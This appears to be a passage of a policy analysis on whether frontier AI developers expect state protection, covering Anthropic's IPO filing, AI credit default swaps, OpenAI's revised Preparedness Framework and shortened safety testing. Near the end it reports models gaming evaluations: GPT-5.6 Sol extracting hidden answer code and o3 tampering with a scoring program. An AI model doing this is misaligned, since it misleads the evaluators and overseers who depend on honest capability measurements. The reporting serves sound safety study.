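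The filing is more useful for measuring fear of the state. In the draft, Anthropic put government contracts at less than 1% of revenue but warned that officials' views of the company could also affect its commercial customers and partners. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) includes another passage, which says that a serious accident at any developer could lead to sweeping regulation of all of them.

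The threat of a backlash gives Anthropic less reason to test when a rival's accident could also trigger one, because Anthropic's own testing can't prevent that accident.

Press accounts disagree about whether the filing covers government seizure. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among its political risks. Two weeks later, Porcaro (2026) wrote in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the filing might omit the risk that the government takes control and pays shareholders less than the company is worth. Both could be right if the filing mentions nationalisation without discussing the price.

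#### Spending commitments

Anthropic's draft filing put its planned spending on data centres and chips at $518 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the amended filing listed about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. An opinion article in Common Dreams says that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the original $518 billion. It argues that such contracts, together with quarterly reports to shareholders, give the company a powerful incentive against any pause.

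However, a bill that is due whatever happens makes waiting more expensive only if the company needs revenue from a new model to pay it. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, nearly twice what it owed for the coming year, so any such pressure was likely to grow later.

Commitments on this scale might look like a bet on a federal rescue, but they also make sense for a company that expects to keep growing. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's close reading of the public filing, suggests competitive pressure as another explanation. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its own models to speed up its research, and that it will not slow down unless the industry does.

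#### The flotation and the model

Anthropic also has more to lose now that it has sold shares in an IPO. In 2025, Trout doubted that many AI startups could pay an unexpected $20 billion. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so it could now pay that amount several times over. At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion.

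That value can stand in for V, the developer's charter value. When the developer comes to expect the state to absorb a share s of the accident loss L, its testing changes by:

(1/k)·ln(((1−s)·L + V)/(L + V))

The cost of delay drops out of the formula, so the cut in testing is the same however strong the competition is. With k = 0.2, L = $50 billion and s = 0.5, a developer with no charter value cuts its testing by about 3.5 weeks. A developer with a charter value of $1.1 trillion that any accident would wipe out cuts testing by less than a day. If an accident would destroy only a tenth of that value, the cut is about six days.

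The numbers are illustrative, and a share price is a rough guide to future profit, but the calculation suggests that liability relief alone should have little effect on a company this valuable. A promise to rescue the company and its owners would have a much larger effect because it would also protect V.

#### How candid the filing is

Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists are common. The warnings also support Anthropic's public argument for an industry-wide slowdown. But a company selling shares wants to seem like a sound investment, and Zvi thinks the draft filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The filing calls safety work "resource-intensive" but gives no cost figure.

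The most informative parts are those Anthropic would have preferred to leave out, such as the ones about its dependence on officials' goodwill. They suggest that in late 2026 its managers saw the federal government at least partly as a threat. This is evidence against strong moral hazard at Anthropic, but it is only weak evidence about a developer on better terms with the White House.

### Default insurance for CoreWeave and Oracle

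Lenders lose money if they misjudge the chance of a rescue, so lobbying distorts their prices much less. When the German savings banks lost their guarantee, the yields on their bonds rose slightly. For companies that build AI data centres, investors watch credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay its debts. The buyer pays a yearly premium, quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 300 basis points, insuring $100 of debt costs $3 a year.

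Traders often assume that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default and lose the other 60%. If the premium is c, written as a fraction, then:

chance of default within five years = 1 − exp(−5·c/0.6)

The table applies this formula to prices from October and November. The October prices come from Westbrook's Reuters article, *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. The November prices come from *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German market report that partly repeats Reuters' reporting.

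| Borrower | Premium in mid-October 2026 (basis points) | Premium in late November 2026 (basis points) | Implied chance of default in five years, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, which rents out computing power | over 1,000 | 1,314 | 67% |
| SoftBank, an investor in AI | 424 | 501 | 34% |
| Oracle, a cloud company | 288 | 356 | 26% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | a record, but far below Oracle's | 94 | 8% |

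Reuters and its data provider put CoreWeave's figure at 68%. All these percentages probably overstate the true risk, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking it on.

A default swap pays out only if lenders lose money, so its price combines the chance that a company gets into trouble with the chance that nobody rescues it. The price alone doesn't show how large each chance is. Oracle's 26% could mean a 26% chance of trouble with no chance of rescue, or a 52% chance of trouble with a 50% chance of rescue.

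The market was not counting on the state to save CoreWeave's lenders. CoreWeave's price is so high that even if traders were certain the company would run into trouble within five years, they could put the odds of a rescue at no more than about one in three. Some of those odds may reflect expected help from Nvidia rather than the state. Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*

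The price of Oracle's credit default swaps is harder to interpret, because traders have used them to bet against the whole AI boom. Trading over seven weeks in autumn 2025 reached about $5 billion, up from little more than $200 million a year before, according to Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*. Few of those traders expected Oracle to default. The premium kept rising in the weeks after Sacks ruled out a bailout and reached 125 basis points in late November 2025. This is weak evidence that investors had lost hope of a rescue, because the premium had been climbing for months and Morgan Stanley's analysts thought that banks hedging construction loans were probably a key driver, as Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025) reported. A fairer test would compare Oracle's premium with those of similar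 borrowers outside AI in the hours around Sacks's post.

Even a perfect measure for CoreWeave and Oracle would reveal little about frontier developers. The two companies own or rent the machines, but they do not decide how long OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model. The government could also let a developer fail while keeping the data centres running under new owners, or rescue the developer but not the companies that provide its data centres, leaving them to go bankrupt.

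### What lenders charge Anthropic

By 2026 investors could also lend against Anthropic's own promises to pay. In June they put $35 billion into a separate company that would buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*, the guaranteed debt paid 5.75% interest, while about $4.4 billion of junior debt that depended on Anthropic's credit paid 8.5%.

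If lenders had considered a federal rescue of Anthropic as dependable as Broadcom's guarantee, they would have had little reason to demand 2.75 percentage points more. Part of that gap compensates junior lenders for being repaid after the others, so only some of it can reflect the missing guarantee. Later evidence also suggests that lenders didn't consider a rescue that dependable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that by late November some junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals yielded over 10%, and that bond investors expected the main rating agencies to rate the company below investment grade.

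These prices are more directly tied to a developer than Oracle's are, and they suggest that lenders expected to bear a substantial part of any loss. But they reflect the beliefs of lenders, who may know less than Anthropic's managers about what officials have said in private. They also concern the company's ability to repay its debts. Lenders would welcome a law that cancelled victims' claims after an accident, but the interest rate can't show how likely they think such a law is.

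## OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework

Interest rates and prospectuses are evidence of what a developer expects from the state, but moral hazard also requires a change in the care it takes. Changes to a safety framework are relatively easy to study because anyone can compare the old and new texts. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The new version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI published this revision three months after its chief executive and President Trump announced a vast data-centre project together at the White House, and one day before it released a major model.

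### The two versions compared

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in every risk category, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the scores with two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

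In this table, a change is stricter if it makes OpenAI do more or act sooner:

| Provision | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Looser: persuasion left the framework, while nuclear weapons and self-replication moved to a research list without thresholds |
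| Unknown dangers | A continuing search for new kinds of risk | Periodic review of the list, with five criteria for tracking a risk | Looser: someone must describe a danger before it counts |
| High threshold for biological weapons | The model helps an expert develop a novel threat, or a person with basic training create any threat | The model helps a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Unclear: the fixed baseline is firmer, but help for experts counts only if the new threat is highly dangerous |
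| Critical threshold for cyberattacks | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "all software projects" | It does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter: a model crosses the line sooner |
| Critical threshold for self-improvement | The model does AI research without people, such as finding a way to halve the computing needed | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Looser: a model crosses the line later |
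| Release of a dangerous model | Score of medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Unclear: the aim is similar, but the test is now a judgement |
| Required safeguards | Tighter security at high risk, with other measures left open | Listed security controls and safeguards for each risk, some covering OpenAI's internal use | Stricter: the duties are more specific |
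| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Looser: fewer events trigger a test |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the scores | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Looser: OpenAI can decide against it |
| Internal reports | A monthly report to managers and the board | Reports on capabilities and safeguards for the models covered | Looser: no regular schedule |
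| Public reports | No explicit promise to publish the scores | Test results and reasons for each major release | Stricter: a new promise, though OpenAI may redact |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | Lower priority, with no schedule | Looser |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The same | Slightly looser: the board no longer has a say in choosing safety advisers or a right to documents without asking |

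Most of the looser changes concern procedure, such as how often OpenAI tests its models and who checks the results. The stricter changes mostly concern what OpenAI must do once a model is dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The revision therefore relieved it of some duties immediately and added heavier ones that would apply later.

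The change to the release rule is hard to classify. Under the beta, OpenAI would rerun its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed, with some justification, because a model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will score low even if a determined user can get round the refusals. The new method lists each plausible way the harm could happen, assigns safeguards to it and measures how well they work. But OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for *sufficiently minimize*, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would suffice against misuse. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls the new rule a large retreat from the old commitments but concedes that in practice both versions rely on safeguards to make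 a dangerous model releasable.

Zvi also thought the cybersecurity thresholds were essentially unchanged, but the new wording later mattered. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company rated its Astra model Critical in September 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. A model can do that without meeting the 2023 wording, "all software projects", so Astra might not have been rated Critical under the earlier version.

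The self-improvement threshold moved the other way. One of its two tests is met if a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes about four weeks instead of twenty, and that pace lasts for several months. Zvi points out that OpenAI would have built about three further generations by the time it could confirm this. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning, but such an agent would have to be much more capable than a model that can do research unaided.

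#### Testing and the change log

OpenAI justified the new approach to testing by citing the pace of its releases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can improve without a long new training run. The company therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up with its releases, along with occasional, slower expert studies. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

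The beta also committed OpenAI to testing versions of a model fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. The new text requires testing a version that almost never refuses, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" over this change. He added that he was happy overall to see an update that nobody had strictly required.

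The word "quietly" has some justification. The framework ends with a log of twelve key changes, which Zvi warned readers not to rely on. The log mentions the lower priority for drills, but not the removal of the monthly reports, the promised audits or the rule about testing after computing power doubles. All of these unlisted changes reduced OpenAI's duties. They may have seemed minor to the people who wrote the log, because the beta already let managers change how often reports and audits took place.

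#### The chief executive's power

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they bind OpenAI. They found that it requests tests for a small minority of known AI risks but requires none. It also allows the chief executive to reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own managers. They conclude that the framework is not a reliable safety policy.

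That may be right, but it is poor evidence of moral hazard. The framework's beta version gave the chief executive the same power in almost the same words, under a different US president and before most of the rival releases of 2025. The weakness therefore cannot be a response to anything that happened between the two versions.

### Why persuasion disappeared

Under the beta, a model scored medium for persuasion if its writing was about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and high if it could sway people as effectively as someone who changes public opinion nationwide. It scored critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Recent OpenAI models had already reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A high score would have blocked a model's release until safeguards lowered it.

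OpenAI may have dropped the category to avoid that obstacle. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked in comments to Goldman and Kahn whether the company was simply chasing revenue. But Coggins and colleagues record that OpenAI's o1 model had also scored medium for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI kept that category.

OpenAI's explanation is that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a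 safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was not the "be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

In practice, this replaces a test for persuasion before release with policing afterwards. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found this reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Zvi answers that a sufficiently persuasive system could do harm that nobody would undo, because the people it had convinced would not want to. His objection is strong for models at the critical level of persuasion and much weaker for models about as persuasive as a columnist.

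Other facts make OpenAI's motive harder to infer. According to Zvi, similar frameworks at other developers did not include persuasion, the category OpenAI dropped. European officials were moving in the same direction, and their latest draft code for AI developers had made testing for disinformation voluntary. Politics could also have played a part. On his first day in office, Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of censoring speech in the name of fighting misinformation. OpenAI may have dropped persuasion to please the new administration, but that would be political accommodation. It would be moral hazard only if OpenAI expected the government to bear some of the losses from manipulation.

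In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how the company meets California's AI law and the EU's code. The framework covers "harmful manipulation". OpenAI had removed this risk from its voluntary rules, so its inclusion in a document written for regulators suggests that the prospect of enforcement affects what the company commits to.

### The rival-release clause

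The clause sits under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has produced or released a system with High or Critical capability in a tracked category, without safeguards comparable to its own. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
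- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The clause is narrower than press summaries suggested. It does not permit a release merely because a rival went first, and it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Goldman and Kahn, for example, wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

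The reasoning behind the revision has some merit. In the earlier testing model, suppose half the people who might have misused OpenAI's system would now misuse the rival's instead. Testing then prevents only half as much expected loss, so the best testing time drops from 8.0 weeks to 4.6, as it does when the state absorbs half the loss. But here even a developer that cared only about preventing harm would test less, because its testing prevents less harm.

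That reasoning depends on facts OpenAI would struggle to establish. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that in May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder, and competitors keep some safeguards secret. The reasoning also requires that attackers know about the weaker system, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The argument is weaker for accidents. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, so the second developer's precautions still reduce the risk.

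OpenAI judges all these questions itself. Zvi likes the duty to acknowledge an adjustment but fears that two developers could each claim the other was the reckless one, so he would want a trusted third party to compare them. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer could end up setting the standard for everyone, either in one sudden drop or through small, unnoticed steps.

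#### Has OpenAI used it?

As of December 2026, there is no known public report of OpenAI using the clause. OpenAI's own conditions require it to announce any use, so a use would be easy to spot if the company followed them.

When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The clause's conditions do not apply to that decision, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. A rival's carelessness could therefore lower OpenAI's standards even if no one invokes the clause.

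With Astra, OpenAI said the Critical rating required stronger safeguards. The clause may not last, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

### January to June 2025

The revision fits neatly at the end of a political sequence and equally neatly at the end of a commercial one:

| Date in 2025 | Politics | Models and frameworks |
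|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes his predecessor's order on AI safety | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in data centres | |
| 4 February | | Google DeepMind revises its framework and makes some precautions depend on what rivals do |
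| 17 February | | xAI releases Grok 3 |
| 24 February | | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 13 March | OpenAI's submission to the federal AI Action Plan asks for relief from state AI laws | |
| 25 March | | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| **15 April** | | **OpenAI revises its framework** |
| 16 April | | OpenAI releases o3 |
| 22 May | The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 |
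| 16 June | The Defense Department awards OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million | |

On the political reading, OpenAI loosened its safety framework in response to the new president's policies. He had revoked an order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, and the next day he publicly backed OpenAI's data centres. In March the company asked for relief from state rules, a month before it revised the framework.

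These events are weaker evidence that OpenAI expected state protection than they look. Stargate's money was private, and the president's enthusiasm for data centres did not commit the government to compensating victims of an accident. The submission shows what OpenAI wanted, as does Friar's "backstop" remark later that year, but not what it expected to get. By 15 April neither chamber of Congress had passed a ban on state laws. However, the end of the reporting duty did reduce federal scrutiny, and it came before the revision.

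The case for a commercial motive starts with R1, which performed close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Users could also modify R1 to remove its safeguards, so it is an obvious example of the kind of release the clause anticipates. Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed within ten weeks, and OpenAI then revised its framework the day before it launched o3. But the o3 launch cannot explain everything in the document, since a company rushing to launch one model would hardly need new thresholds for self-improvement.

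A third possibility is that neither sequence had much influence on the date. The beta was sixteen months old, OpenAI had always called it a living document, and reasoning models had changed how the company worked. Large organisations also take time to rewrite their rules, and outsiders don't know when OpenAI began the revision.

### Reading the revision as evidence

The framework mentions rivals and the faster pace of releases, but never suggests that the government might absorb a loss. This omission is no more informative than the one in Anthropic's prospectus. Suppose that a developer counting on government protection would say so in a published framework one time in a hundred, and that any other developer never would. The omission then lowers the odds that OpenAI was counting on protection by only 1%.

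The passages on competition are a little more informative because they drew criticism of OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause showed "competitive pressure" governing the company's decisions, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race to the bottom was speeding up. None of the critics they quoted brought up state protection. OpenAI describes the revision as the product of experience and a sharper focus on the worst risks. Even in the clause, it presents lower safeguards as harmless when a rival has already raised the danger, and does not say that it loses customers because of safeguards. Williams and colleagues found no framework in which a developer openly gives commercial disadvantage as a reason, though they suspect it is one.

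Other developers' frameworks are a better test than OpenAI's wording of whether such clauses came from closeness to the White House. Anthropic adopted a similar clause on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election. It promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever lowered its safeguards, but did not commit to staying more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind followed two weeks after the inauguration, then removed its most explicit sentence about rivals in September 2025, under the same administration. Neither company was a partner in Stargate, and Anthropic was among the first to write such a clause, which is evidence against that explanation.

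The comparison explains much less about the rest of the revision. It does not show why OpenAI stopped promising audits and monthly reports. Checking whether its rivals cut similar duties at the same time would help little, because the evidence would still cover one company and one date, far too little for the kind of analysis that Gropp and colleagues could run on hundreds of banks. The looser rules also do not prove looser conduct, since OpenAI could have kept testing as carefully as before. What an institution puts on paper can differ from what it does, and the American banks that received public capital could likewise report better ratios while making riskier loans.

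The revision supports the narrower claim that by April 2025 OpenAI wanted more freedom to decide case by case how much to test and whom to tell. Competition is the simpler explanation, and the text offers at least some support for it. The company's internal drafts would be far more useful for explaining the changes than the published version. If OpenAI had deleted the audits and persuasion from a draft before November 2024, Trump's victory could not have been the reason.

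## Reports that developers cut testing time

Testing time is better evidence of a developer's conduct than its framework, which shows what it has promised. Press reports say that testing time at OpenAI fell from six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to a few days for some models two years later. OpenAI had already cut a major set of tests to one week by May 2024, eight months before President Trump returned to office, so his administration's policies can't explain that fall. The figures are incomplete, and a short test can be as good as a long one if the developer has found a faster way to run it.

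### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the framework's tests into a single week to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had chosen, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources.

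A member of the team that ran the tests also confirmed to the paper that they were completed in a week. He said that this was enough time, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat it. He also described preparations that the one-week figure does not reflect. The team had done dry runs for a few weeks and had evaluators ready in several cities. In April it had agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

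These people knew first-hand when things happened and how the work felt. They could not know whether longer testing would have found anything, and employees had expected the model to pass. But their account shows that the leaders chose the launch date before they had the results, as a company would if it thought delay was expensive.

According to GPT-4o's system card, which the blogger miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside testers had access to successive versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before release. Testing therefore lasted about ten weeks if counted from the first version outsiders saw, or one week if counted from the start of tests on the model OpenAI meant to launch.

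### The Financial Times report and the outside evaluators

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. They described less thorough tests, with less time and fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and a current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. City AM attributed the change to a race with Google, Meta and xAI.

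Eight sources are a lot for a story like this. Each could speak reliably about their own deadlines, but probably few saw the whole testing programme, including any automated tests. The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the change look more recent than it was, because it leaves out GPT-4o, which had a single week of testing a year earlier.

Outside evaluators have described their own access, and one case closely fits the newspaper's account. METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, examined GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It received an earlier version of the model a week before release. METR thought large risks were unlikely, but mainly because of what it already knew about models of that kind. Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations* reproduces a post in which METR wrote that its tests were not enough to rule out such risks.

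OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times article. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI put METR's work at 15 days, while METR's own report, as quoted by miclchen, says it took "only three weeks". The longer figure may include the time METR spent analysing its results. Either figure is at least twice the time METR had for GPT-4.5, so the newspaper's "days" was fair for some releases but understated the time METR had for o3.

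### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

Google called the accusation "inaccurate", according to Fortune (2025), and argued that the March release was a preview. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a technical report once the finished models were generally available, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Google DeepMind last updated the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on 27 June, according to *Model cards*, an index on its website. Fortune also reported that one expert on AI governance called the April card "meager", and that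 in August a group of British lawmakers wrote of "a troubling breach of trust with governments".

The late model card does not show that Google cut its testing short. Google might have finished its tests in March and been slow to write them up, or it might have released the model with tests still running. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all. The preview defence is weaker than it sounds, because the public could use and misuse the model from the first day. Google did at least publish something within a month, unlike xAI, which released Grok 4 that July without a system card.

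### Access periods up to 2026

The table lists the dated figures for outside evaluators, with the testing time in the last column. Most of the figures come from miclchen's list, which stops in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, researched that list and miclchen spot-checked it, so the less prominent entries deserve some caution.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Days from first access to release |
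|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022 | Unknown, at most about 7 months |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside testers | From early March | About 70 |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 15 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 9 |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | One week, earlier version | 7 |
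| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days of work, earlier versions | 15 or more |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | From 22 September, early version | 7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days of tests from 13 November | 11 |
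| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | From 24 January | 12 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, two earlier versions | Not stated |

Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods. METR received GPT-5 exactly four weeks before release, which just meets that minimum. None of the later models in the table with a known figure comes close, so the code did not make four-week windows routine, whatever other influence it may have had on developers.

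Testers had different amounts of time with Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days, its American counterpart had a one-week window, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version 12 days before release. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than those 12 days. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

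Developers' and evaluators' statements about later models in 2026 often describe effort or access without giving dates. METR (2026) received the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. This was much better access than it had to GPT-4.5, but its report of 26 June doesn't give a start date. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI told users that its safeguard testing was already more intensive than for any earlier release and would continue during a preview period. At the general launch, OpenAI claimed its "most extensive evaluation period yet". If that refers to length, it would reverse the trend the Financial Times described, but "extensive" could equally mean more tests in the same number of days.

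METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only one other evaluation report on a 2026 model, for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR has shifted some of its effort to studying how developers use and supervise AI systems internally. A model used internally can do damage before its release date, and a count of days before release does not measure that danger.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute until after release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute's testing time for that model, as defined here, was therefore zero. The reason may have been a restriction on foreign access rather than haste, since only selected American organisations could use the model.

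### Whether automation explains the shorter tests

OpenAI answered the charge of rushing in the framework it revised four days after the Financial Times article, saying that automated tests let it work faster. This is reasonable in principle, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Outsiders can test the claim by checking which dangers the tests covered, how much effort went into each, whether the final model was the one tested, and whether the results could still change the release decision.

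Coverage remained fairly good for o3. METR tested its ability to act autonomously, Apollo tested it for deception, and Pattern Labs gave it hacking challenges. The American and British government institutes also had early access, and their tests together covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also has a section on the UK institute's tests of the model's cyber safeguards. Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 suggests weaker coverage, though it concerns Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Testing for new dangers requires new experiments, which someone has to design before a computer can run them.

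Depth is harder to judge, but METR's reports give some idea of where automation helps. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt at a task, its largest budget at the time, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so more computing would have added little. On other points, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI that it says it did not verify. It assumed, for example, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that nothing in training had taught the model to hide relevant information. An automated test can't verify most of these assurances either, because they concern what happened inside the company.

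Scores can also mislead until people have read what the model did. METR's main test estimates the task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on this test more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it dropped those attempts. METR considered none of these estimates robust, and running the test faster would not have changed them.

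Something similar had already happened with o3, which tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts at one task. A company that relied on the automatic score alone would have overestimated the model's ability at that task. For other dangers, the error could instead make a model look safer than it is.

The evidence is mixed on whether evaluators tested the final models. METR's published work on GPT-4.5 and o3 used earlier versions, although OpenAI says it also gave o3's assessors the final candidates. An earlier version may lack abilities or safeguards that the released one has. Automation ought to help, since automated tests take little effort to repeat on the final model. A developer that cites automation to defend short testing periods should therefore be able to publish full results for the version it released.

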